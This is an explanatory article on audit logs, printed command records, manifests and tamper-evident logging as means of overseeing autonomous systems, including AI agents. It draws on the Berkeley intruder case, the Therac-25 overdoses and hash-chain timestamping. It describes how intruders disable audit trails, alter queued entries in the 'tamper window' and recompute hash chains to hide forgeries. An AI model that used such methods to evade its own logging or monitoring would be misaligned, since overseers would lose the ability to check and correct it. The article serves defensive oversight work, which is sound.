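# Audit logs, printed command records and file manifests as means of overseeing autonomous computer systems

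## What these records are and what they can show

People who run computer systems that act without constant supervision usually keep records of what those systems do. An *audit log* is a time-ordered record of the instructions a system received and the actions it took, kept so that others can check it later. A *hard copy* is a record on paper or another medium that the recorded system cannot alter. A *manifest* is a stored list of the files, versions and settings that make up a system, usually with a hash of each file. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value calculated from data; it changes if the data change, and nobody can feasibly produce other data with the same hash.

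Autonomous computer systems range from nightly maintenance scripts to trading programs and *agents*, which are AI systems that work on a task using tools such as a command line or a browser. The log of one agent run, called a *transcript*, contains the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results, and its reasoning where the operator recorded it.

Someone who was not watching can use these records to work out afterwards what happened. The records prevent nothing unless a person or another program reads them and acts.

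### A program that deletes the wrong files

Suppose a company runs a cleaning program every night at 02:00 to delete old temporary files from a scratch directory. On Tuesday afternoon someone edits the program's settings and enters the wrong directory. That night the program deletes 3,300 of the company's project files instead, at five a second. It finishes at 02:11, and the operator does not arrive until 08:00.

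The audit log has a line for each deletion, with the time, the file's name and the account under which the program ran. The operator can use these lines to list the files to restore from the backup, but not to find the cause, because every line records a successful deletion, just as on a normal night. To find the cause, the operator compares Monday's manifest with Tuesday's. The program's hash is the same in both but the settings file's hash differs, so somebody changed the settings, not the program, between the two manifests. The operator cannot recover the old setting from the hash and needs a stored copy of the file to see it.

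A printout of each command, made as the command runs, is most useful if the log was in a directory that the program emptied, because the paper copy survives. If the log also survives, the operator can check it against the printout, and a line that appears only on paper suggests that someone edited the log on disk. Paper is harder to search, though. A record of 3,300 lines, at sixty to the page, fills 55 sheets, and an operator looking for a file name has to read through them.

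### Reconstruction and replay

*Reconstruction* means working out from records, after the event, what instructions a system received, what it did and in what order. The strictest way to do it is *replay*, which means running the system again from its recorded starting state and inputs to reproduce what it did. Write S₀ for the starting state, c₁ to cₙ for the inputs in order, and f for the rule that takes the system from one state to the next. Then:

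S₁ = f(S₀, c₁), S₂ = f(S₁, c₂), and so on up to Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, cₙ)

The manifest, together with stored copies of the files it lists, gives S₀, and the log gives c₁ to cₙ. If the system is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always lead to the same next state, a second run ends in the same Sₙ, and an investigator can halt it at any step to inspect the state. The operator in the example could load Tuesday's files onto a spare machine, set its clock to 02:00 and watch the same 3,300 files disappear. Running it again with Monday's settings would show the project files surviving, which tests the cause in a way that reading the records cannot.

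The idea is also used in fault tolerance, where engineers keep several copies of a service so that it survives the failure of one machine. Schneider (1990), in *Replication Management using the State Machine Approach*, described a general method for managing such copies. According to *State machine replication*, a set of university lecture slides on that work, deterministic machines in this model reach the same state if they receive the same sequence of commands. An investigator relies on the same fact but runs the second machine days later.

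The formula fails if even one input is missing from the log. If the cleaning program also read a list of protected files from a network drive, and nobody logged that list, the second run may delete different files. Random choices also break the formula unless the system logs each random number it draws as another input. Order matters because f takes the inputs one after another. Copying the project files to the archive and then deleting the originals leaves an archive, but deleting them first leaves nothing to copy. If the copy and delete commands come from machines whose clocks disagree by three seconds, the logs may not show which came first.

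These obstacles can be overcome on an ordinary computer. *Cooperative ReVirt* describes a logger, ReVirt, that can rerun a virtual machine (a whole computer imitated in software) instruction by instruction. It logs every non-deterministic event, meaning external input and the timing of interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause to handle a device. An administrator can then examine memory and disks at any instruction before, during or after an attack. AI models are harder to replay because they can give different outputs for the same input.

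### Where the practice came from

Security logs grew out of billing records. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a consultant's study for an unnamed customer, found that the customer took its audit data from the records its mainframes kept for accounting. Staff compiled audit reports weekly or monthly and sent most of them to the data processing department. The study concluded that audit trails at computer installations in general were rarely complete and almost never suited to the needs of security officers. Some systems counted the pages that moved between files and processor but did not distinguish reading from writing, because accounting did not require it.

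The firm proposed two programs. One would run daily, pick out the records of users on a watch list, compare each session with that user's past behaviour and print the exceptions. The other would, on request, list in time order all activity involving one user, job, file or device. The estimate for building and installing both was 42 person-weeks.

Three years later the US government wrote auditing into a standard, the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book after its cover. The department first issued it in August 1983 and revised it in December 1985; James Anderson was among the acknowledged reviewers. The Orange Book sorted computer products into classes, from D for minimal protection to A1. From class C2 upward, a product had to be able to keep an audit trail and protect it from alteration, destruction and unauthorized reading.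 Each entry had to give the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Log-in entries also had to give the origin of the request, such as the terminal, and entries for opening or deleting a file had to name the file. The purpose, according to a companion handbook, the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), was to record enough to reconstruct a complete sequence of security-relevant events.

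### Four properties of a usable record

To be reliable enough for oversight, a record must be complete, unaltered, in the correct order and attributed to whoever gave the command. A log can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others.

Completeness means that every relevant event has an entry. It is the hardest property to check because a missing entry leaves nothing to examine. James P. Anderson Co. noted that programmers could often reach database files directly, below the level at which the application kept its log. In the extreme case, a user could take control of the operating system and prevent it from recording his actions. The firm suggested continuously comparing the running system code with a reference version, in effect using a manifest to detect what a log cannot show. It also suggested keeping a separate audit trail for each major component, so that an intruder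 would have to disable several at once, but acknowledged that this would make more work for the people reading them.

Gaps also arise without an intruder. When a disk fills up, a system might halt, slow down, switch to temporary storage, or stop auditing, according to the National Computer Security Center. Halting keeps the record complete, but it also lets anyone who can fill the disk stop the machine. Administrators can save space by choosing in advance which events to log, but they cannot know which events will matter later.

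Integrity means that entries stay as the system first wrote them. An *append-only* log accepts new entries but lets nobody change or remove existing ones. A *tamper-evident* log lets a reader detect changes to past entries, even if it does not prevent them. Hash chains and Merkle trees, which link entries through their hashes, are common ways to build one. In 1987 the National Computer Security Center suggested a write-once device as a protection. It noted that an intruder could not alter what the device had already recorded, but could still write spurious entries and tamper with entries waiting in memory. Any false entries written to the device would also be permanent.

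The same guide called for accurate or at least synchronized time stamps wherever a system keeps several logs, so that events can be put in the correct order. However, one user's work is hard to follow in a list sorted only by time. On the mainframes that James P. Anderson Co. examined, that work could begin on one machine, continue as a batch job on another and return to the first, and its records would be scattered among those of other users. The firm concluded from its experience with a prototype that the records of one job should be grouped together. An investigator therefore needs a job identifier to follow a single piece of work and a common clock to relate it to other work.

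Attribution connects an action to whoever commanded it. A log records only an account name, so a thief with a valid password appears in it as the legitimate user. In the overnight example, the log names the cleaning program's own account. To find the person responsible, the operator has to look up the entry for Tuesday's edit of the settings file, which can identify someone only if the account belonged to one employee rather than a whole team. James P. Anderson Co. proposed checking such findings against the building's entry records. Administrators are harder to trace because they can switch the log off, act unrecorded and switch it on again. The National Computer Security Center suggested giving the powers to turn auditing off and on to different people.

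Recording unrecognized names from failed log-ins makes break-in attempts easier to trace, but it can also put passwords in the log, because people sometimes type a password where the system expects a name. The guide recommended leaving unrecognized names out of the log on most systems.

### Instruction, action and reason

An instruction, the action that follows and the reason for that action are separate facts, and a log may hold only one or two of them. In the example, the instruction was to delete old files in a named directory, and the action was 3,300 deletions. The reason might have been a typing slip, a misread request or malice, and the log would look the same in each case. The Orange Book's list of fields doesn't include a reason. Its success-or-failure field records whether an operation succeeded, not whether it was wise, so the log would mark every deletion as a success despite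 the harm to the company.

Investigators make mistakes when they confuse what a system was told to do, what it did and what it was authorized to do. A log entry for a command does not prove that the system carried it out. An action with no matching instruction may mean that the log has a gap or that the system did something nobody asked for. An authorized action can still be misuse, and James P. Anderson Co. thought it practically impossible to detect by statistical means a legitimate user who goes slightly too far. An AI agent's transcript may seem to show more because it can include written reasoning, but that reasoning is only evidence of why the agent acted, not proof.

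### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system logs N actions an hour, reading one entry takes t hours, and r people read without a break. Each hour of activity then produces N × t hours of reading, and the readers can do r hours of it in that time. When N × t exceeds r, the backlog grows by N − r/t entries an hour.

If a system takes 600 actions an hour and each log entry takes thirty seconds to read, an hour of activity takes five hours to review. Two people reading around the clock would get through 240 entries an hour and fall behind by 360 an hour, or 8,640 a day. Keeping pace would require five people reading at all times, which means fifteen people working eight-hour shifts. A system ten times as fast would require 150.

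Reviewers who cannot read a whole log usually read a random sample. If a fraction p of all actions are violations, the chance that a sample of s entries contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, a 95% chance of finding one requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2 entries, rounded up to 2,995. Reading them at thirty seconds each takes about 25 hours, and the figure is nearly the same for a log of a hundred thousand entries as for one of ten million. This assumes that the reader recognizes every violation. A reader who spots only half of them needs about 5,990 entries.

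Reading a random sample of entries is a good way to learn whether misconduct is common, but a very poor way to find a single disastrous act. If exactly one of the N entries in a log is bad, a random sample of s entries has probability s/N of including it. In a log of 100,000 entries, the same 2,995 readings have a 3% chance of including the bad entry, and a 95% chance requires reading 95,000 entries.

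James P. Anderson Co. allowed for sampling but worked mainly on a program to choose what people should read. Its prototype compared each session's connection time, data volume and similar measures with earlier sessions that had used the same files, and reported any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. The firm put such values in the five percent range, but for a normal distribution the correct figure is about one percent (1.96 standard deviations would give five). Even at one percent, 10,000 ordinary sessions would produce about 100 reports on each measure, and the firm expected nearly all exceptions to be harmless.

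A filter of this kind would have caught the cleaning program easily, provided that the program normally deletes a few dozen files a night. It is much weaker against irregular users, because someone who logs in at all hours has no unusual login times to flag. A security office also has to choose which users to examine first. The study assumed that an office would have between 50 and 100 cases in hand, out of what might be thousands of users.

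### Detection delay

The daily filter would have reported the deletions only at its next run. *Detection delay* is the time between an action and the moment a person who can respond learns of it. How much it matters depends on how long the harm takes. In the example, the delay was six hours from the first deletion, and the harm took eleven minutes. To save half the files, someone would have had to learn of the deletions and stop the program within five and a half minutes. A more detailed or better protected log would not have changed the number of files lost.

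Early practice allowed long delays before records were reviewed. The National Computer Security Center advised reviewing the audit trail at least once a week, though it acknowledged that a week might well be too long. It also wanted administrators to be able to retrieve entries within minutes of their recording. With weekly reviews, an average of three and a half days passes between an action and the start of the review that covers it. That delay may be acceptable when the threat is an employee who copies a few documents every month.

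The Orange Book addressed speed only in its highest classes, B3 and above, where a system had to watch for an accumulation of suspicious events and notify the security administrator immediately once they passed a threshold. The 1983 edition left the response to the administrator. *DoD Standard 5200.28*, a summary of the differences between the editions, shows that the 1985 revision also required the system itself to "take the least disruptive action to terminate the event" if the events continued. The National Computer Security Center gave as examples locking the user's terminal, ending the suspect process and, as a last resort, halting the whole system.

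A rule that stopped the cleaning program after 100 deletions outside the scratch directory would have ended the incident in twenty seconds, while the operator slept. But somebody would have had to think of that rule beforehand, whereas a log can record a mistake that nobody foresaw.

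## Two investigations in 1986, one with a printed record and one without

Mainframe operators once had a printed record much like the one in the overnight example. On a large IBM machine of the 1960s, the operator's console was an electric typewriter connected to the computer. The operator typed commands on it and the system printed its replies and warnings on the same continuous paper, so the sheets showed both in order. After a crash, staff read back through the paper to find out which jobs had been running and how the operator had answered the system's last prompts, and the next shift read it to see what the previous one had left unfinished. The paper was kept for these uses, and it protected the record against tampering only as a by-product.

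When screens replaced typewriters, messages scrolled out of sight and operators needed a separate record of them. IBM still calls this record the "hardcopy log" in z/OS, its current mainframe operating system. The log contains commands, replies and system messages, but z/OS normally writes it to disk, where someone with enough authority over the machine can delete it.

Two investigations that began in 1986 show how useful a record kept outside the machine can be. Staff at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, printed an intruder's keystrokes as he typed them. With no such record, a physicist at a cancer clinic in Tyler, Texas, had to rely on an operator's memory to work out why a radiation machine had given two patients fatal overdoses.

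### The intruder at Berkeley

In August 1986 an intruder attacked the computers of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute that did no classified work. The first sign was that an accounting program could not balance its books, because someone had added an account without a billing address. Soon afterwards the National Computer Security Center reported that someone at the laboratory had tried to break into one of the Center's computers. The laboratory's staff removed the new account, but then noticed someone acting as system manager and trying to modify the accounting records.

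*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer by training, and his colleagues let the intruder carry on while they recorded what he typed and tried to trace him. They attached line printers and other recorders to all the incoming lines. A remote user's keystrokes reached the computer as electrical signals on a serial line, and a second device on the same line could receive the same signals. The computer neither ran the printers nor stored their output, so the intruder could find no trace of them there, even after he had given himself a system manager's powers, and he could not delete what had already been printed.

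Software on the computer could have recorded the same keystrokes, but Stoll gave several reasons against it. It would have needed high privileges and might have opened new security holes, it could have slowed other work down, and it would have warned the intruder that someone was tracking him. The intruder checked who else was using a machine, disconnected quickly if he saw a system manager, and searched the staff's e-mail for signs that anyone had discovered him. He also switched off accounting and audit trails wherever he could. Because an e-mail mentioning the printers would have made them much less useful, the staff discussed security by telephone. They also planted several false e-mail messages to reassure him.

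Within days the printouts showed how the intruder became system manager. The text editor Emacs had a mail feature that ran with the system manager's privileges and could move a file into any directory, including the system's own. He wrote a short program that would grant him those privileges, used the mail feature to put it in place of a utility that the system ran periodically, and waited for the system to run it. The printout showed that one person had arranged both steps, while the computer's own log might have shown only a mail program moving a file and, later, the system running a routine job.

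Once the staff knew which lines he used, they recorded the traffic in both directions and captured nearly every session on paper or on a nearby computer's floppy disk. Over ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers, many of them on MILNET, an unclassified US military network, and get into more than 30. The printouts recorded the passwords he chose and the words he searched for, including "nuclear" and "norad". The staff could also use them to count his failures. About half of the 450 machines were unavailable when he called. He tried obvious account names and passwords on 220 machines and got into about 5 percent of those.

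The staff also worked out some of what he did on his own computer, which they had never seen. They watched him copy files of encrypted passwords from machines he had entered. Within a week he came back and logged in to new accounts with the correct passwords, all of them English words, common names or place names. They concluded that he was encrypting dictionary words one by one and comparing the results with the stolen files. From the time he took and the passwords he found, they estimated the size of his dictionary and the speed of his machine.

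The printouts did not identify him. Some of his stolen accounts had German passwords, he used AT&T's version of Unix commands rather than Berkeley's, and the delays in his file transfers suggested that he was overseas. These clues puzzled the staff, who believed he was a student at the nearby university. Finding him required tracing the connection. The trace led first to a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems allowed outsiders to dial onward at the company's expense, and later to two German universities and a public telephone connection in another German city.

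Technicians could not narrow this down to one telephone because the intruder seldom stayed connected for more than a few minutes. The staff wrote fake memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a US missile-defence programme, and left them on an obscure computer for him to find. He spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. The work took nearly a year. The police had caught some suspects by the time Stoll published, but he did not know how far the prosecutions had gone.

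### Why people could keep up with him

The intruder typed at human speed, and people read faster than they type. Suppose he entered a command every ten seconds and a reader needed five seconds to understand each one. In the earlier formula, N is 360 an hour and t is five seconds, so an hour of his activity takes half an hour to read. One reader could follow him and still have time to telephone somebody, but would have no spare time if hundreds of AI agents were issuing commands at once.

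The staff knew from the printouts which accounts the intruder had stolen, so they set personal computers and line analysers to watch the incoming traffic for those names, and nobody had to sit by the printers all night. When one of the names appeared, a modem called the operator's pocket pager. Stoll wrote that if an attack began at four in the morning, he was out of bed, logged in to several computers and talking to the FBI by 4:02. If the intruder started to delete files, the operator could disconnect him or disable the command. If he began to download something sensitive, the operator could add noise to the line that looked like an ordinary network fault.

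Two minutes is a short detection delay for an intruder who explores other people's files for months, but not for every kind of harm. In the overnight example, the company would have lost 600 files in that time. A person typing at ordinary speed can also delete a whole directory with one short command, so the staff could keep up partly because this man was collecting information and tried not to erase anything.

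Telephone records and audit trails at other sites showed that the attacks had started many months before anyone at Berkeley noticed. Before he was discovered, when no printer was running, the intruder had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time. Stoll thought that a patient might have been severely injured if the staff had not caught him.

### The overdoses at Tyler

The Therac-25 was a medical accelerator, a machine that treats tumours with a beam of electrons. It could also convert the beam into X-rays to reach deeper tumours. This required a beam current about 100 times greater and a metal filter to even out and weaken the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each mode. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL),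 relied on software for much of this protection.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) described six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, two of them at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler. Leveson and Turner had to assemble their account from lawsuits, letters and government agency files. Leveson pointed out in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents.

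On 21 March 1986 the operator at Tyler was preparing to treat a man's upper back with 180 rads of electrons. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment was about 200 rads. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, because most treatments used them. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready, and she switched it on.

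After a moment the machine stopped and the screen showed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine described this only as a "dose input 2" error, and the clinic's manuals did not explain it. An AECL technician later testified that it meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed that 6 of 202 units had been delivered, along with a "treatment pause", which indicated a minor problem. Pauses were common and had never hurt anyone at the clinic, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The machine stopped again with the same message.

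The operator could not see or hear the patient in the shielded room because the video display was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. After the first dose, he felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back, and he was getting up to find help when the second dose hit his arm. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on an area about a centimetre wide. He died five months after the accident.

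Two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce a Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, said the company also told him that it knew of no other overexposures, although it had investigated one that happened in Hamilton, Ontario, eight months earlier. The engineers suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April.

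Four days later the same operator treated another man, who had skin cancer on his face. She made the same correction, and the same message appeared. He died three weeks later.

Hager took the machine out of service immediately and worked through the procedure with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After a great deal of effort they made Malfunction 54 appear. The right keys produced it only if the correction was typed quickly, and Hager had to practice before he could cause the fault whenever he wanted. The next day an AECL engineer telephoned to say that he could not reproduce it. Hager explained that the correction had to be fast, and the company then reproduced the fault on its own machine and measured a dose of 25,000 rads. On 15 April, AECL told every clinic to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and disable the switch under it.

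### Eight seconds

The fault depended on speed because several tasks ran on the Therac-25's computer at once and passed information to each other through shared variables. After the operator entered the mode, one task moved the turntable to match it. Another looked up the beam settings for that mode and then set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The magnet routine was supposed to check for corrections during this time, but a programming error made it stop checking after its first pass.

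If the operator changed the mode after that first pass and had the cursor back on the command line before the eight seconds were over, the turntable moved to the position for electrons but the beam settings stayed at those for X-rays. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked for such a mismatch. Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on the relative timing of the two tasks. Since the fault required fast editing, an engineer testing the machine at a careful pace could spend a day without seeing it, even though an experienced operator in a hurry could cause it twice in three weeks.

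The clinic had little to learn this from beyond the prescriptions, Hager's calibration checks, the operator's memory and what the patients said. The screen had displayed the malfunction number and the dose but kept no history. The Therac-25 could print a copy of the screen or of its set-up values, and one of its routines captured selected values at the end of each treatment. Leveson and Turner mention no printout from either treatment at Tyler. At Marietta, Georgia, where the first overdose occurred in June 1985, someone had disabled the feature that printed the treatment prescription, so that clinic had no hard copy of the treatment data.

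A printed copy of the screen would probably have misled the investigators at Tyler. The operator's correction appeared on the screen, so the page would have shown electron mode, settings verified by the machine, and a dose that was too small. A copy of the final values leaves out the order and timing of the entries, which caused this accident.

A log of keystrokes with times would have preserved both. It might have shown an "x" in the mode field at 0.0 seconds, the cursor on the command line at 2.5, an "e" in the mode field at 4.5 and the cursor back on the command line at 6.5. An engineer could have replayed those keys at those times on 22 March, and the fault would have appeared. Timing is one of the inputs, as in the replay formula, and a list of keys without times would have left the engineer unable to reproduce the fault, as AECL's engineer was when he telephoned Hager. With logs for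 the rest of the clinic's 500-plus patients, an investigator could also have compared fast corrections with slow ones and found a limit at about eight seconds.

Such a log would not have shown the mismatch unless it also recorded the turntable position and beam settings. It might not have persuaded the company either. AECL's quality control manager testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem at two clinics in 1985 and thought it had fixed the problem. Leveson and Turner saw no way to tell whether this was related to the accidents at Tyler. Engineers who believe an overdose is impossible may not search a log for its cause. Still, a recording that reproduced the fault whenever anyone replayed it would have been much harder to dismiss than a patient's burn.

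Leveson and Turner wrote that the Therac-25's developers had apparently violated basic principles, including that ways to get information about errors, such as software audit trails, should be designed into a program from the beginning. They thought the basic mistakes were poor software engineering and building a machine that relied on software for its safety, and that neither better records nor correcting individual errors would have been enough to make it safe.

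The Therac-20 is evidence for their point. Its software contained the same error. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started. Frank Borger, the school's physicist, heard about the Tyler accidents and found by experiment that certain unusual ways of correcting an entry blew the fuses. The protective circuits had stopped the beam each time, so nobody received an overdose while the cause was unknown.

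### What each investigation needed from its records

The staff at Berkeley needed a record on paper, outside the computer, because the person they were watching could have altered any file on the machine once he became system manager. Nobody at Tyler was trying to hide anything, so an ordinary file on the Therac-25's own disk would have been good enough for Hager, provided that it recorded every keystroke with its time.

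The two cases also differed in how far a record could protect the people at risk. At Berkeley, the staff could read what the intruder was doing as he did it and interrupt him. At Tyler, nobody reading a log could have helped the first patient, because the overdose took less than a second. A log could have helped the second patient, who was overdosed 21 days later, but only if someone had understood it by then. To stop an overdose already in progress, the machine needed an automatic limit. In June 1986, AECL proposed a new circuit that would shut the beam down after one excessive pulse, independently of the software. Until then, the software had shut the beam down only after three high readings, which took 0.3 seconds.

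Hager was fortunate that his operator remembered everything. When a Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a patient in January 1987, the operator was unsure whether an error message had disappeared from the screen, and it remained unclear whether he had returned the turntable to its treatment position with the hand control or at the console. AECL's engineers again could not reproduce the fault. The best evidence was an accidental record, a sheet of film that the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another sheet with the turntable in the position meant only for aiming, where the beam should never be on, and the two appeared to match. After a week of checking the hardware, AECL turned to the software and found a different error from the one at Tyler.

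### The limits of paper

A busy line soon fills more paper than anyone can search quickly by eye. At 1,200 bits a second, a common modem speed in the 1980s, a connection carries about 120 characters a second. An hour of continuous text at that rate fills 5,400 lines of eighty characters, or 90 sheets at sixty lines to the page. Stoll and his colleagues kept a shorter record to consult, a logbook summarizing the intruder's traffic, their traces and their suspicions. They still found clues to the intruder's origin in old notes only months after writing them. They used computers to search live traffic for stolen account names.

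A printer can also jam or run out of paper, and nothing on the last sheet shows how much is missing. The only copy can burn, or someone with a key to the room can take it. Physical evidence is easily thrown out before anyone knows it matters. At Yakima, an earlier patient had developed a striped burn that the slotted trays used to shape the beam could have explained, but the trays had been thrown out by the time the staff decided the burn was abnormal. A digital log is easier to copy, and its keeper can still use paper to protect it by publishing only its hash, for example in a newspaper.

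A printer records only the traffic on the lines it is connected to. The printers at Berkeley recorded the laboratory's own lines, so the staff had to infer which sites the intruder had entered by other routes. The method also required unencrypted traffic. A printer attached to a modern encrypted connection would print meaningless characters, so today the recording has to happen at one end of the connection, closer to a machine that the intruder may control.

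Inaccurate clocks made the printouts harder to match with other records. The laboratory's system clocks had drifted by several minutes, which made the accounting files misleading. The clock used for its local network records was wrong by several hours, and nobody knew what file format those records were stored in.

Few of the other sites seem to have read their own records. Operating systems could already record failed log-ins in 1986, and the intruder's attempts on hundreds of computers must have left many such entries, but only five sites contacted Berkeley about the attempts. Stoll concluded that system managers were not watching for intruders. Several military bases had noticed someone trying to get in by telephone, but had not bothered to trace the calls.

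## How a log is made tamper-evident

Most logs are files on the machine whose actions they record, so whoever controls the machine can usually edit them. An intruder like the one at Berkeley can do so once he has a system manager's powers. An operator who wants to hide an accident can do so without breaking in, because he already controls the machine.

### Moving the log out of reach

The simplest remedy is to send each entry over the network to a log server, a second computer that accepts new entries but does not let the first machine change old ones. An intruder then has to break into both machines to change old entries undetected. This assumes that the server has its own passwords and administrators, that those administrators are honest, and that entries leave the first machine before the intruder can stop them.

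The last assumption can fail because logging programs often queue entries in memory and write them out a moment later. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls this delay the tamper window. An intruder who gains full control of the machine can alter the queue during this window so that the entry recording the attack never reaches the disk or the server.

Another remedy is the write-once device that the National Computer Security Center suggested in 1987. Two research systems, HardLog and OmniLog, close the tamper window by sending each entry to such a device as the event happens. According to Zhao and colleagues, this slows a busy computer considerably, because it must finish writing each entry before it continues. The special hardware also makes these systems impractical in the cloud.

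The operator and any outside auditor also have to trust the device. Some write-once products use ordinary hard disks and enforce the rule in software, so an insider with access to the disks can bypass it. Crosby and Wallach (2009) pointed out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a remote auditor cannot verify that the storage was write-once. They wanted log keepers to have to prove that their logs are intact, which requires a way to check the entries themselves.

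### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry has a hash that covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash. Write xᵢ for entry number i, hᵢ for its hash, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. Then:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ xᵢ)

Because h₃ depends on h₂, and h₂ on h₁, the latest hash depends on every entry so far and on their order.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The hash before the first entry is 0. Suppose the cleaning program from the overnight example logs how many files it deletes each night: 42 on Monday, 3,300 on Tuesday and 38 on Wednesday. Monday's hash is 42, Tuesday's is 7 × 42 + 3,300 = 3,594, or 94, and Wednesday's is 7 × 94 + 38 = 696, or 96. If someone then changes Tuesday's entry to 45, recomputing the hashes gives 39 for Tuesday and 11 for Wednesday,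 which don't match the recorded 94 and 96.

| Night | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the forgery | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Tuesday | 3,300 | 94 | 45 | 39 |
| Wednesday | 38 | 96 | 38 | 11 |

A reader who recalculates Tuesday's hash gets 39, which does not match the 94 in the log. If the forger replaces the 94 with 39, Wednesday's hash no longer matches. Deleting Tuesday's entry also fails, because Wednesday's hash would then have to be 32.

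But if the forger also replaces the 96 with 11, the chain is consistent again. The hash function is public and fast, so anyone who can edit the whole file can recalculate the whole chain. The forgery can be detected only if someone kept a copy of the 96 where the forger cannot change it. Removing the last entry is even easier, because 42 and 94 form a valid chain on their own, and only someone with the 96 would notice.

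That person needs only a hash, not a copy of the log, because one real hash, typically 32 bytes long, can reveal a change to any entry before it. (The toy function has only a hundred possible values, so about one forged log in a hundred would end in 96 by chance.) The hash does not protect later entries, so a company that sends its latest hash to an outside accountant every Friday can still rewrite up to a week of entries.

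### From time stamps to newspaper advertisements

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the telephone research company Bellcore, developed a way to spread such hashes among outsiders while working on the related problem of proving a digital document's date. Their 1991 paper, *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, uses the laboratory notebook as its model. A scientist makes dated entries in order on numbered, sewn-in pages, leaves no page blank, and has a notary stamp the book or a manager sign it. Tampering with the book usually leaves marks, but someone can change a digital file without leaving a trace on the disk.

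They considered a service that receives the hash of a document, adds the date and time, and signs the result. Sending only the hash keeps the document private, and the signature shows that the service handled the request. However, nothing stops a corrupt service from signing a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore linked the certificates, so that certificate number n was:

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

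Here t is the time, ID is the customer's number, y is the hash of the customer's document, and L is linking information from the previous certificate. The service also tells each customer who made the next request.

The service cannot give a document a future date, because the certificate would have to contain requests that have not yet arrived. It cannot backdate a document either, because other customers already hold the certificates issued just after the false date, and those certificates do not contain the document's hash. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask to see the next customer's, then the one after that, for as long as they like. According to Haber and Stornetta, the only way left to cheat was to prepare a false chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

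Their other scheme needed no central service and instead used the document's hash to pick k witnesses at random, each of whom signed the date. If a fraction ε of the possible witnesses are dishonest, a forger has to try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes before finding one that picks only dishonest witnesses. With one dishonest witness in ten and k = 10, that is about ten billion attempts.

A newspaper provides far more witnesses. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposed combining many customers' hashes into one and printing the result in a daily newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter all their copies. In *Genesis of Blockchain*, Haber recalled that his and Stornetta's company, Surety, began doing something similar in 1995 with a small classified advertisement in the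 national edition of the Sunday *New York Times*. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, the company prints one value a week, and a customer can check a certificate against it without Surety's help.

Such an advertisement preserves a log's hash on paper, but unlike the printouts at Berkeley, it contains none of the entries. The hash can only confirm that a surviving digital copy is genuine, so it can't be used to reconstruct the log if the digital copy is lost.

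Tamper evidence also depends on the hash function staying secure for as long as the record matters. Haber has warned against assuming this. He said in a talk that cryptographers had known since the mid-1990s that they could break MD5, a hash function still in wide use, according to a report by the accountants' society NYSSCPA, *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future*. People can now produce two different files with the same MD5 hash.

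Bayer and colleagues proposed using a better hash function to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together, before anyone broke the old function. They acknowledged that the 1991 paper was mistaken in suggesting that the certificate alone be renewed, because once someone can make two documents with the same hash under the old function, the certificate fits both.

### Keys that change with every entry

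A weekly hash leaves recent entries exposed. To protect them sooner, a machine can attach a message authentication code, or tag, to each entry as it writes it. A tag is a short value calculated from the entry and a secret key, and nobody without the key can calculate the right tag for a changed entry. A permanent key would not help much, because the machine needs it for logging and an intruder who takes over the machine can read it. The solution is to keep changing the key and destroy the old ones:

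1. Before logging starts, the auditor chooses a random key k₁, gives it to the machine and keeps a copy elsewhere.
2. The machine uses k₁ to tag the first entry.
3. It calculates k₂ = H(k₁) and overwrites k₁.
4. It uses k₂ to tag the second entry, calculates k₃ = H(k₂), overwrites k₂, and continues in the same way.

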